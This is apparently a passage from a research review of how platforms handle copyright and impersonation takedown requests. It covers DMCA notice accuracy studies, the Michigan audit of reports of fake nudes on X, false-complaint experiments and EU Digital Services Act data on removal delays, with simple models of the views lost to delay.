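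The second group, "DMCA Auto", received too many notices to read. One service received fewer than ten notices a month in about 2009 and over a million requests a month by the time of the study. These companies used software to check that each notice was complete and pick out suspicious ones for staff. Some removed most reported items within minutes, but nobody looked at most of the requests.

"DMCA Plus" services went further than the law requires by filtering uploads, blocking known files from returning, letting trusted senders remove material directly, or signing private agreements with copyright owners. *Notice and takedown* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017), the peer-reviewed version of the interview study, reports that automated handling often turned into DMCA Plus. Smaller companies worried that courts or copyright owners would come to expect filters that only the largest companies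 could afford.

Most services removed an item when they were unsure, whichever method they used. Four told the researchers that they removed everything reported to them. Another described refusing a doubtful notice as "betting the company", because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while a company faces almost no risk for removing something wrongly.

Uploaders rarely challenged removals. Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none. Some services thought the legal language in the notices frightened users, who also had to give the complainant their name and address. One respondent said allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints about their former wives' pictures to learn where the women lived. A system for impersonation complaints that passes on the uploader's details could create the same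 danger.

### How many notices were wrong?

To measure accuracy, Urban and colleagues took a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million Lumen received between May and October 2013. Google Web Search had received 99.8 percent of the 108 million. The researchers and a team of law students compared the material each request targeted with the work it had supposedly copied.

The researchers classed a request as "questionable" if the notice or the page gave a clear reason to doubt its validity. They did not try to decide whether it was legally invalid, because that would often have required facts they didn't have. In 26 percent of cases they could not examine the material, usually because it was gone, and they treated those requests as valid unless other evidence cast doubt on them.

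They found 28.4 percent of the requests questionable. *Takedown in two worlds*, the peer-reviewed article on the same notices (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), puts the figure at 31 percent. In 4.2 percent of the sample, the targeted material clearly was not the work named in the notice. Many of these mismatches came from crude keyword searches. A request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*, and one for HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Some companies also kept reporting links to file-sharing sites that had closed more than a year earlier.

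The researchers expected different problems among smaller senders, so they examined a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search. Most of these came from individuals and small businesses, and 70.2 percent were questionable. But one woman in Sweden had sent more than half of the sample. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of herself and used the copyright form mainly to report forum posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. She sent Google nearly a million requests in six months. When her requests are excluded from the sample, 36.8 percent of the rest were questionable.

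| Reason for doubt | Web Search, mostly automated | Image Search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Targeted material clearly not the work named | 4.2% | Not reported separately |
| Work or targeted material poorly identified, or another legal requirement missing | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not really about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
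| Sender may not own the copyright | A few cases | 6.1% |
| Work probably in the public domain | Not reported separately | 1.0% |

Some requests had more than one problem, so the rows do not add up to the total. Automated senders had more trouble identifying material, while individuals more often had a real grievance that copyright law did not cover. Excluding Miller, 6.1 percent of the Image Search requests raised privacy concerns, typically from people who wanted a photograph of themselves removed. Another 1.3 percent involved complaints of online impersonation or harassment.

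A Google help page gives similar examples of requests the company has refused. One person in the US asked it to remove links to court proceedings that mentioned her, claiming that her name was copyrightable. Others wanted blog posts removed because they connected their names with allegations or negative comments.

### Did the researchers overstate the problem?

Supporters of stronger copyright enforcement attacked the report soon after it came out. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called it "a policy piece masquerading as an independent study". Google had helped fund the report, although the researchers said neither Google nor their other funder, the Sloan Foundation, had directed the work or seen the results before publication.

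One of their complaints was that 1,826 requests were too few to represent 108 million. This is mistaken, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many requests the researchers examine and hardly at all on the size of the archive. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the largest possible margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,826) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points. For the clear mismatches it is narrower, at about 0.9 points. That puts the number of mismatched requests in the whole archive between roughly 3.5 and 5.5 million.

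Madigan and Hartline had a stronger case against the word "questionable". A remix may or may not be fair use, and a request to remove one is not necessarily a mistake. News reports that nearly 30 percent of notices were "questionable" could easily lead readers to think that all of those notices were wrong. The 4.2 percent figure is a better estimate of obvious errors, though probably a low one, because the researchers often gave senders the benefit of the doubt. The 28.4 percent figure is better understood as the share of notices that a person should have checked.

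The critics also pointed out that Google complied with 97.5 percent of requests, which in their view undercut the claim that many notices failed to identify the material. But a search engine can remove a link without identifying which item on the page infringes copyright. High compliance may even make the problem worse. If Google refused 2.5 percent of a set of requests in which 28.4 percent were questionable, it would have granted at least 91 percent of the questionable ones. The two figures come from different sets of requests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an acceptance rate is a poor measure of accuracy. The same caution applies to Bing, where Microsoft reports accepting 99.71 percent of about 255 million addresses in figures labelled January to June 2026, but counts only requests that met the legal requirements.

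Their most important objection is that the sample contains no evidence about sites such as YouTube and Facebook, where most impersonation victims need removals. The sample comes from Google's search engine, which does not host the pages it links to, so removing a link leaves the material online. Google also usually has no relationship with the person who posted the material, and the law doesn't require it to tell them about the removal. Urban and colleagues acknowledged this limit and warned against applying the figures to other services.

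### Disputes and counter-notices on YouTube

YouTube has since published some of the missing figures. Its open webform, which any copyright owner can use, receives many more bad notices than its restricted tools. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reports that 83.8 percent of the webform claims covered in the company's first report led to a removal. YouTube classed 8.6 percent as abusive and 6.5 percent as invalid. For the second half of 2023, Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate of attempted abuse through the webform at ten times the rate for the restricted copyright removal tools.

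YouTube uploaders contest removals more often than the 2016 interviews suggest. An early report showed counter-notices against 5.2 percent of webform claims, according to Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*. The rate was over 7 percent in late 2023 and 9.9 percent in 2025, when uploaders sent about 267,000 counter-notices. Other platforms may not see the same increase, because YouTube makes counter-notices fairly easy to file and many of its users know something about copyright.

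Content ID, YouTube's file-matching system, operates on a much larger scale. Van der Sar (2026) reports in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* that the system produced a record 2.5 billion claims in 2025, up 14 percent from the year before. Uploaders disputed only 0.51 percent of them, but that came to 12.8 million disputes, of which they won about 67 percent.

YouTube cites the low dispute rate as evidence that mistakes are rare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replies that creators feel pressured not to dispute claims. The dispute rate and the success rate of disputes are compatible with a mostly accurate system, since people are more likely to dispute a claim when they expect to win, but also with a large number of mistakes that nobody challenges. Successful disputes amount to about 0.34 percent of all claims, and some of those succeeded only because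 the claimant didn't reply in time. Working out the true error rate would require checking a sample of undisputed claims.

Erickson and Kretschmer tracked 1,839 music parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012, many of which copyright exceptions should have protected. According to their later review, 40.8 percent had disappeared within four years, but they could attribute only 32.9 percent of those removals, or roughly 250 of about 750 videos, to copyright notices. Researchers who find that a batch of AI fakes has vanished should be equally careful about attributing the removals to complaints, because scammers also delete their own uploads and platforms close accounts for other reasons.

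### How far the comparison with impersonation holds

Copyright and impersonation complaints differ most in who sends them. Google could process copyright requests in bulk because it knew most of the senders. In 2013, members of its trusted-sender programme sent 95.4 percent of the requests that Urban and colleagues sampled. Impersonation complaints come from many more people, most of whom have never filed one before. Sony Music, which has made 135,000 requests over AI songs, is in a similar position to the trusted copyright senders, and platforms could give other record companies and talent agencies the same kind of bulk access. The folk singer Murphy Campbell is more like the individuals who wrote to Google Image Search.

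Access to YouTube's copyright tools is already unequal. TorrentFreak reports that 308,556 people filed just over 3 million claims through the site's open form in 2024, or about ten each. Content ID handled 99.43 percent of all copyright actions that year, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Just over 9,000 partners had access to Content ID in late 2022, and YouTube expected them to have a dedicated team with expert knowledge.

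Several services also told Urban and colleagues that they always had a person check notices from small senders, because those were the most likely to be mistaken. This precaution is reasonable, but it may make an impersonated individual wait longer than a record company. Manual handling of copyright notices is still the better model for an impersonated person's complaint. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), written for a Stanford project on platform liability, compares these simpler operations with how platforms handle defamation and hate speech.

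Automated copyright enforcement also needs something to search for. A company working for a film studio has a list of titles, and Content ID has reference files. A company looking for fakes of Campbell might have only her name. A search for it would turn up her real albums, reviews of them and other people called Murphy Campbell. Keyword searches can confuse *Girls* with *New Girl*, so software that sent notices based on her name could get a lot of her own work removed.

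Ownership is also easier to prove in most copyright cases. A record company can usually produce a contract, whereas identity and consent are harder to establish for a cloned voice. A politician could also report a genuine but embarrassing video as AI-generated. The copyright studies contain almost no evidence on how often platforms judge identity, consent or authenticity correctly.

Giving people the right form for impersonation complaints should prevent some of the errors found among small senders of copyright notices. Many of the people who misused Google's copyright form were complaining about photographs of themselves, and a rule about likeness might have given them valid grounds. One service told Urban and colleagues that a web form and a clear explanation of copyright had greatly reduced the number of users' quarrels that became formal complaints. However, 15.4 percent of the requests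 in the Web Search sample had compliance problems, even though forms had nearly eliminated missing signatures and statements. In almost all of these requests, the sender had not properly identified the work or its location.

Software strained the copyright system by making notices almost effortless to send. An impersonated singer usually fills in each form by hand, so fakes of her could increase a hundredfold with little change in the number of complaints. A platform could then answer every complaint within a day and still host most of the fakes. If victims start using AI agents to find and report fakes, platforms will receive a flood of notices, as they did with copyright, and these will be harder to check than the copyright notices Google receives.

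Platforms tend to remove doubtful items after copyright notices, but they may not do the same for cloned voices, where most face no threat comparable to copyright damages. They are more likely to do so under laws with large penalties for missed requests, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

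## What planted reports and test uploads found

Researchers can test a takedown system by posting material themselves, complaining about it and timing the response. They know what they posted and whether the complaint is true, while people who study archives of takedown notices often have to guess. In 2024 a team at the University of Michigan used this method on X to compare two ways of reporting fake nude images. X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours. The 25 reported under X's nudity policy were all still up three weeks later.

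### The Michigan audit

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures of five women who do not exist. All five were white, looked to be in their twenties or thirties, and were nude from the waist up. The researchers ran each face through facial recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure it did not resemble a real person. They then posted each picture once from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. To keep the accounts as similar as possible, they gave them no biography or profile photo and had them follow popular accounts about cooking, sport, photography and pets.

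Another five accounts each posed as one of the invented women in the pictures. Together they reported five of the uploaders for copyright infringement and the other five for non-consensual nudity, with a separate report for every post. Both types of report used almost the same core message, in which the woman claimed either to own the copyright in the photo or to be the person in it, said she did not consent to the post, and asked for it to be removed immediately.

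The team waited 10 to 12 days before sending the nudity reports and about a week longer before sending the copyright ones, partly to give X a chance to find the images on its own. X removed none of them in that time. The images in the nudity group stayed online for about a month, including three weeks after the team reported them.

| | Copyright | Nudity policy |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days of the report | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
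| Time from report to removal | About 13 to 25 hours; 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Required on this form only | Street address, link to the original image, legal declaration | Official identification |
| Consequences for the five uploading accounts | Temporary suspension, and an email containing the complaint | None |

X's written policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, but X did not even message the five uploaders in that group.

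The copyright route was faster, but X emailed the whole complaint to the uploader, including the complainant's name and street address. A real victim who used it would have revealed where she lives to the person who posted her picture.

### Was it the law that made the difference?

Li, the lead author, says in the university's announcement, Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026), that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Legal pressure is the most likely explanation, because a platform that ignores a copyright notice risks losing its safe harbour, whereas in 2024 no federal law required X to act on the nudity reports.

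But the two routes differed in other ways too. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so a reviewer had to decide whether the woman had agreed to the post, while a copyright complaint included a link to the original for the reviewer to compare with the post. Either difference could explain why X might refuse a nudity report or ask for more evidence. It is harder to see why they would lead X to leave all 25 reports unanswered.

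The wording of a complaint can also matter. In a trial run, X answered a short copyright message by asking for more information, so the researchers added the legal statements that the procedure requires. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging app Telegram, compared publishers that preferred reports with supporting context and publishers that wanted only the web address. Where Telegram had not explicitly confirmed a takedown, a median of 31.4 percent of reported posts came down after copyright complaints in the first group and 12.7 percent in the second. Only three of the 14 publishers that responded preferred bare addresses, and because the publishers chose for themselves, other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Still, a victim writing her first complaint is unlikely to know what a platform's reviewers want to see.

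The sample of 50 images is small, and it may represent even fewer separate decisions. X removed all the copyright-reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, which suggests that a person or program handled them as a batch. The audit may therefore have recorded five copyright decisions instead of 25. If X also handled the nudity reports in five batches, it removed all five copyright batches and none of the five nudity batches. If X had picked five of the ten batches at random, all five would have come from the same reporting route in two of the 252 possible combinations, or about 0.8 percent of the time.

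The difference between the routes is therefore fairly secure, but five failures do not prove that X never removed anything under its nudity policy. A route that succeeded 45 percent of the time would still fail five times in a row in about one such test in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

It is also unclear how well the result applies to a fake that is spreading. The test posts had a median of seven views, and nobody liked, shared or commented on them. X might have reacted faster to an image that thousands of users had seen and reported, or to one of a celebrity. The team tested only one platform. It also used only pictures of young white women, so that any differences in how X treats complainants of different races and genders would not affect the comparison, though those differences might be important in themselves.

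In one test, the researchers posted the same picture twice on X and reported one copy. X left the other copy up, even when the same account had posted both. A victim of mass impersonation with 40 copies to remove would have had to find and report all 40. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now requires platforms to look for identical copies, which should spare victims some of that work, but not if the 40 pictures are all different.

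### The ethics of posting fake nudes

The university's ethics board classified the audit as "not regulated" because it had no human subjects. Li and colleagues thought the study still raised ethical problems, and that the classification showed the limits of relying on such boards. X's staff or contractors might have had to look at the pictures without being asked first. The team chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, and it did not promote the posts. The image generator was another problem, since developers often train such models on pictures of people who never agreed to it.

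The copyright complaints were also false, because the complainants did not exist and the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in a picture that a machine generated without human authorship. Li and colleagues argue that breaking the rules was in the public interest, and compare it to other researchers' use of fake profiles to detect discrimination by hiring websites. They also point out that X receives more than 150,000 copyright complaints a year, so 25 more added little to its workload.

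The audit also tested accuracy, though the paper doesn't present it that way. X accepted all 25 false copyright claims, which came from owners who did not exist. It had little reason to doubt them, since each claim linked to an apparent original, but a scammer could prepare the same evidence to get a real person's genuine photograph removed.

### Since the 48-hour duty began

The images went up about two years before the FTC began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2026, so the results are older than the paper's scheduled conference publication in October 2026 suggests. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit under the new law. A repeat would be especially informative because the nudity route now has a legal deadline and penalties. If X removed most of the images within 48 hours, Li's explanation would look much stronger. If it still ignored them, the cause would more likely be the form,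 the identity check or a lack of staff.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, looked for reporting forms at 16 services three times between 12 May 2026 and 19 May, when the duty took effect. It found some way to report a sexual deepfake at every service except Apple's App Store. Apple let users report an app for "pornography" but had no option for deepfakes, and it did not answer Indicator's questions.

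Finding a form often took persistence:

- **No account, no form.** Indicator could not find a link that worked without logging in at five of the 16 services, including Apple, Bluesky, Roblox and Twitch. Roblox said that it would add one on 19 May. Someone whose picture is on a service she has never joined may have to open an account there to complain.
- **Missing from the app.** Indicator found no dedicated option in the apps of Snap, TikTok or YouTube, although TikTok and YouTube had web forms. Instagram had a small note at the bottom of a reporting screen, which led to a form outside the app.
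- **Unclear labels.** Bluesky listed deepfakes under "Adult content", and Tinder put them under a safety or privacy concern. Tumblr's option mentioned the Act and non-consensual images but not AI-generated ones, so a victim could reasonably wonder whether it covered a fake.

Search engines may not be much help in finding the official forms. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, who found that adverts for paid removal services can push those forms down the results. Some of these services do not specialise in sexual deepfakes.

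Indicator did not submit any reports, so its review covers only the start of the process. X would have passed a check like this one in 2024, because it had a working form with a box where the complainant could explain what had happened. Yet it ignored every report the Michigan team sent. By May 2026, X had added an option that names the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Meta told Indicator that it had complied with the Act for several months, but an outsider would need to submit test reports to confirm that.

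In a later European study, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched Google in late September for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. Results for ten members still pointed to CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized in June. A victim's name can therefore still appear beside a deepfake site's in Google almost four months after the site has gone. The researchers did not file any complaints, so they could not measure how Google responds to them.

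### A generated song on a real band's page

Maiberg, a journalist at the news site 404 Media, tested whether streaming services would stop an AI song uploaded under a real band's name before anyone complained. None of the four services stopped the song, which was released on Lathe of Heaven's pages in September 2026, even though the band's Spotify page was verified.

The song was a poor imitation. It sounded nothing like the band's earlier work, the vocals did not resemble those of its singer, Gage Allison, and the cover did not match the band's usual style or logo. A fan would have noticed immediately, but voice matching would probably have missed it because there was no cloned voice to match. A check on whether the person delivering the song had any connection with the band would have stopped it.

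Maiberg writes that neither the streaming services nor the distributors are taking responsibility for the problem. According to Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026), Spotify said it was investing heavily in detection and working with distributors to block misdirected releases at the source. It was also developing a tool that lets musicians approve releases before they appear on their profiles. Spotify announced the tool in March, but it was still in a limited trial in mid-September. Amazon Music said it was improving its detection and its monitoring with partners and rights holders.

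Spotify's approval tool would address the weakness Maiberg exposed, because musicians would not have to discover fakes after their release. But someone has to approve or refuse each release, and Spotify acknowledged that profiles nobody actively manages are especially vulnerable. These include many dead artists' profiles. Unless Spotify holds back new releases on such profiles by default, the tool will mostly protect musicians who were already monitoring their profiles.

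One journalist's test with one song shows that the gap existed at four large services, but not how many such uploads distributors or streaming services catch. Estimating that would take dozens of attempts through several distributors, with the consent of the artists whose pages the researchers would use.

### False complaints against lawful texts

Faster removal helps only if platforms can recognise bad complaints. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Researchers have tested similar incentives since 2003 by sending false copyright complaints about texts that anyone may publish.

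Christian Ahlert and two colleagues at Oxford put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, on two websites, one with a British internet provider and one with an American one. They then complained by email on behalf of a nonexistent "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation". The British provider took the site down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions (Ahlert, 2004, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*).

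Copyright Evidence's *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*, a summary of the original paper, explains that the American provider insisted on the wording that US copyright law requires, such as a statement of good-faith belief. The researchers stopped there because they were unwilling to make a false declaration. Nobody at the company seems to have looked at the page, and it might well have removed the text if the researchers had made the declaration, so its response is weak evidence of better judgement. The requirement might not deter a fraudster who is using an invented name.

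Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, ran a larger version in 2004. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that the group posted an 1871 text by the Dutch author Multatuli with ten providers. The page stated that the work was in the public domain. A fictitious legal adviser then complained from a Hotmail address. The customer, also fictitious, did not respond to any questions, so each provider had to decide for itself.

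Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another sent the complainant the customer's phone number, private email address and year of birth without being asked. Two of the seven first made him fill in a questionnaire. He gave a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and repeated his claim without adding evidence, and both providers told their customer to take the page down.

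Of the three providers that left the text up, one never dealt with the complaint, and another distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Only XS4ALL gave any sign of having read the page and noticed that the author had died in 1887, and it had ignored the first two complaints. So one provider in ten reached the right answer by checking the material, in a case that a minute's reading could settle. It is much harder to establish whether an actor agreed to a voice clone.

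These tests took place more than 20 years ago, and none of the ten Dutch providers explained on its home page how to complain. Large platforms now have standard complaint forms and specialist staff. Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren later extended the method in *Black Box Tinkering* (2017). They put infringing and lawful material on Israeli hosting sites to see what the sites blocked at upload as well as what they removed after a complaint. They argued that outsiders need such experiments because platforms reveal little about how they decide what to block or remove.

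In *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement* (2022), Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec used a laboratory experiment to study how over-removal by platforms and uploaders' reluctance to object reinforce each other. Participants played platforms and uploaders for money. When uploaders could appeal to an independent body, with the platform bearing the cost if it was wrong, participants playing platforms made fewer wrongful removals and those playing uploaders challenged more of them.

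The independent dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act work similarly, since the platform pays the fees if the uploader wins. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of the fee, which would be very difficult on a real platform, but the participants were deciding about small sums. A satirist who wants to stay anonymous has other reasons not to appeal, which paying her fee would not remove.

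### From 25 reports to 135,000

Planting reports is a good way to find out whether a reporting route works at all. It can also show the effect of legal pressure if researchers send matching reports by two routes or repeat the test after a law changes. None of these experiments included a complaint about a cloned voice, so evidence of how platforms handle those complaints must come from other sources.

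Small tests are much worse at detecting occasional failures than frequent ones. A platform that ignores one in every 100 valid reports would have a 78 percent chance of handling all 25 reports in a test correctly (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). Researchers would need about 300 reports to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At the same failure rate, Sony Music's 135,000 requests would leave about 1,350 fakes online.

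Sending 25 reports also cannot show how a platform behaves when complaints pile up. X's batches suggest that it can handle several reports about one picture efficiently, but reports about thousands of different people would be harder to group. An experiment large enough to create a backlog would be hard to justify because it would delay help for real victims. Researchers could instead send a few reports every week and see whether removals slow down when complaints surge, but they would need the platform's own figures to identify those periods.

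Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to include TAKE IT DOWN requests in their transparency reports. It also warns that generative AI can produce many distinct images faster than a victim can report them. A test that measures only the response to each report would not detect this problem.

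## What platform records and models say about delay and backlog

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit a record to a public database each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. Each record gives the date the item was posted and the date the platform acted, so researchers can calculate takedown delays for far more items than they could by planting test posts. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for 2024 in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* and found average delays from about six days on TikTok to more than nine months on YouTube.

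### Delays on five platforms

The team kept only records in which the platform gave illegality as its reason. In more than 99 percent of records, the platform cites its own terms instead. The team also left out X because its data looked suspicious, and LinkedIn and Pinterest because they had too few relevant records.

Truong and colleagues summarised each platform in one number, the mean delay τ before removal. They fitted a curve in which every item has the same chance of removal each day, however long it has been up, so the share still online after t days is e^(−t/τ).

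| Platform | Records from 2024 | Fitted mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The data contain more very old items than the curve predicts, so Truong and colleagues call these estimates optimistic. The records also omit anything that nobody has removed yet. But a long average delay partly reflects the age of a site. Removing one video from 2014 adds ten years to YouTube's total delay, and TikTok has no videos that old in its European archive.

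The age problem is most obvious for privacy violations, the category that seems closest to impersonation. The fitted mean was 8 days on TikTok and 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, on YouTube. A video YouTube removed in 2024 after six and a half years went up in 2017 or 2018, when very few people could make a convincing fake. Most of YouTube's 17,737 privacy records therefore probably concern real footage. The filter also excludes anything YouTube removed under its own privacy guidelines, which it uses for most complaints about AI likenesses.

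TikTok's records are more useful because they separate intimate images from fraud. Non-consensual intimate images stayed up for a mean of 6 days, and fraud for 54. The fraud category isn't limited to content that uses someone's likeness, but scam adverts with a cloned face would fit it. One possible reason for the gap is that a person who recognises herself in a nude image has a strong motive to complain at once, while a viewer may need weeks to realise that an investment advert was a fraud.

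### Before the notice or after it?

Platforms report being much faster than this. Truong and colleagues found that most platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice in 2024, and that earlier reports for Germany and Austria showed 80 percent of removals completed within 24 hours. They conclude that much of the delay probably occurs before anyone has detected or reported the item.

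A median, however, can hide long delays for a minority of notices. If a platform handled 80 percent of notices within a day and took an average of 30 days over the rest, its mean response would be between six and seven days, which is enough to explain TikTok's whole delay. YouTube's mean delay is 286 days, and the slow fifth would have to wait nearly four years after the notice to produce it. Most of YouTube's delay must therefore come before the notice, unless the notices in YouTube's reports are very different from those behind the database records.

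Nobody outside the companies can settle this for individual items, because the database doesn't include the date of the notice. Truong and colleagues want the EU to add that date. The answer matters for legislation because legal deadlines run only from the complaint.

TikTok's global figures for the first quarter of 2026 look even better. ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* gives a proactive removal rate of 99.3 percent, with 94.4 percent of flagged content removed within 24 hours. IT-Online reports that automated systems detected 178 million of the 184 million videos TikTok removed that quarter. These figures cover every kind of rule violation, while Truong and colleagues studied a tiny and unusual subset of removals, so both sets of numbers can be right. The 99.3 percent is a share of the videos TikTok removed, so fakes that nobody noticed do not lower it.

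### How far to trust the records

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the database against the summary reports that the same platforms publish under the same law. They used 630 million records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, the first period in which the summaries had to follow a standard template.

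A platform's database records and its own report should roughly agree on how many times it acted after an ordinary user's notice. Snapchat's database records listed 1,755,538 such actions, but its report listed 2,961. YouTube had 210,933 in the database and 418,761 in its report. X reported 388,095 but had no matching records in the database. Facebook's figures were much closer, with 186,213 in the database and 155,213 in its report. For priority notices from trusted flaggers, YouTube's report listed 84 actions and the database listed one.

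Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right, or whether the companies made mistakes or counted differently. For instance, a platform might count notices in one source and affected items in the other.

The database is no better for counting AI fakes, because a count based on its "synthetic media" content type would place nearly all of them on X. X applied that label to almost all of its roughly 218,000 records, while TikTok submitted 169 million records and never used it. According to X's records, staff handled practically every item without automation on the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

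These problems weaken the delay estimates but don't overturn them. Truong and colleagues had already excluded X, and a mismatch in the number of actions doesn't mean that the dates are wrong. But a company can change its average substantially by filing many decisions in the wrong category or leaving them out. Snapchat's figure of 136 days is the least reliable because it comes from the smallest sample and Snapchat later had the largest mismatch over notices. Misfiling alone is unlikely to explain the nearly fiftyfold gap between TikTok and YouTube, although YouTube's older archive explains some of it.

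Researchers can't use the database to measure recurrence either. In a typical entry from May 2026, TikTok stated that it removed an item after a report and cited its rule against harassment and bullying (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*, 2026). Records like this don't link to the item or identify a user, so a researcher can't tell whether ten removals concerned ten people or one person ten times.

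### What a delay costs in views

#### A simulated network

Truong and colleagues also simulated how different removal delays affect the spread of illegal posts. Their network had 10,006 accounts, with a follower pattern taken from Twitter and about 180 connections per account. At each step, an account could post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing, and it was more likely to reshare posts that were appealing, recent and popular. One new post in 100 was illegal. When the platform removed a post, the post disappeared from every feed.

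The simulations used mean delays from two hours to 739 days, with 70 runs for each setting. Another 70 runs, in which the platform removed nothing, served as the baseline. With mean delays below about nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95 to 100 percent on every measure. With a mean delay of one day, it reduced views of illegal content, and the number of accounts that saw any, by only about 60 percent. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the share of illegal content in people's feeds. The delays measured for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than 46 days.

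The thresholds depend on a network that behaves like Twitter. The simulated accounts saw posts only from accounts they followed, whereas TikTok and YouTube recommend videos from strangers. The researchers also assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If a fake of a celebrity is more appealing than an ordinary post, late removal would help even less than it did in the simulation.

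#### The same trade-off in one formula

A much simpler calculation gives similar results and makes the assumptions easier to change. Suppose interest in an item fades exponentially, and its views, if nobody removed it, would come at an average age of v days. The share of its views that would arrive at age t is then (1/v)e^(−t/v) per day. Suppose also that removal follows the curve Truong and colleagues fitted, so the item is still online at age t with probability e^(−t/τ). Multiplying the two and adding up over all ages gives the share of views that happen before removal:

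∫₀^∞ (1/v) e^(−t/v) e^(−t/τ) dt = (1/v) / (1/v + 1/τ) = τ / (τ + v).

The share of views that remcannot be prevented depends only on the ratio of the mean delay to v. If v is one day, a mean delay of six days leaves 6/7 of the views, or about 86 percent, and a mean delay of six hours leaves 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. For a delay of one day, the formula gives 50 percent. The simulation gave about 40 percent because removing a post also prevented people from resharing it.

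A platform that removes every item exactly 48 hours after publication leaves 1 − e^(−2) of views, again about 86 percent. Random removal with a mean of two days would leave only 67 percent, because some items would disappear in their first hours, when viewing is highest. A platform that always takes the full 48 hours allowed therefore loses much of the benefit of removal.

In practice the 48 hours start with the notice, so the time needed to find the item comes on top. If finding takes a mean of d days and the platform then takes exactly r days, the share of views that removal prevents is

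v / (v + d) × e^(−r/v).

Again assume that v is one day. If victims take a mean of six days to find a fake and the platform takes 48 hours to respond, removal prevents about 2 percent of the views. Cutting only the response time to two hours raises that to 13 percent, while cutting only the mean search time to six hours raises it to 11 percent. Making both cuts raises it to 74 percent. The two factors multiply, so even a very fast response prevents few views when the search is slow.

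#### Is one day realistic?

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked how Facebook users engaged with posts from news providers. They estimated that removal prevented only 24 to 30 percent of the engagement that removed posts were predicted to receive. An earlier study of posts by US news sources around the January 2021 attack on the Capitol put the figure at 21 percent, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council.

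Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that posts received 83.5 percent of their engagement in the first 48 hours, close to the 86 percent that the formula gives when v is one day. But posts typically received half of their engagement within three hours, while the formula puts the halfway point at nearly 17 hours. Engagement on Facebook is concentrated in the first few hours and then declines slowly.

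A curve with two speeds fits both figures fairly well if 60 percent of views come at a mean age of two hours and the rest at a mean age of 54 hours. On this curve, removal after a mean of six hours leaves 49 percent of views, compared with 20 percent under the simple formula. Removal after a mean of six days leaves 88 percent, about the same as under the simple formula. So the simple formula overstates how much fast removal reduces views on a site like Facebook, but the choice of curve makes little difference to the estimate for slow removal.

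Attention lasts much longer on some other sites. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives for posts, where a half-life is the time a post takes to get half of its reactions. Dividing a half-life by 0.693 gives v, and putting v into the formula gives the shares below. These shares are rough because they ignore the early burst.

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Views before removal, mean delay of 6 hours | Views before removal at exactly 48 hours | Views before removal at the 2024 mean delay |
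|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, now X | 24 minutes | 91% | Nearly all | No estimate |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 70% | Nearly all | Over 99% |
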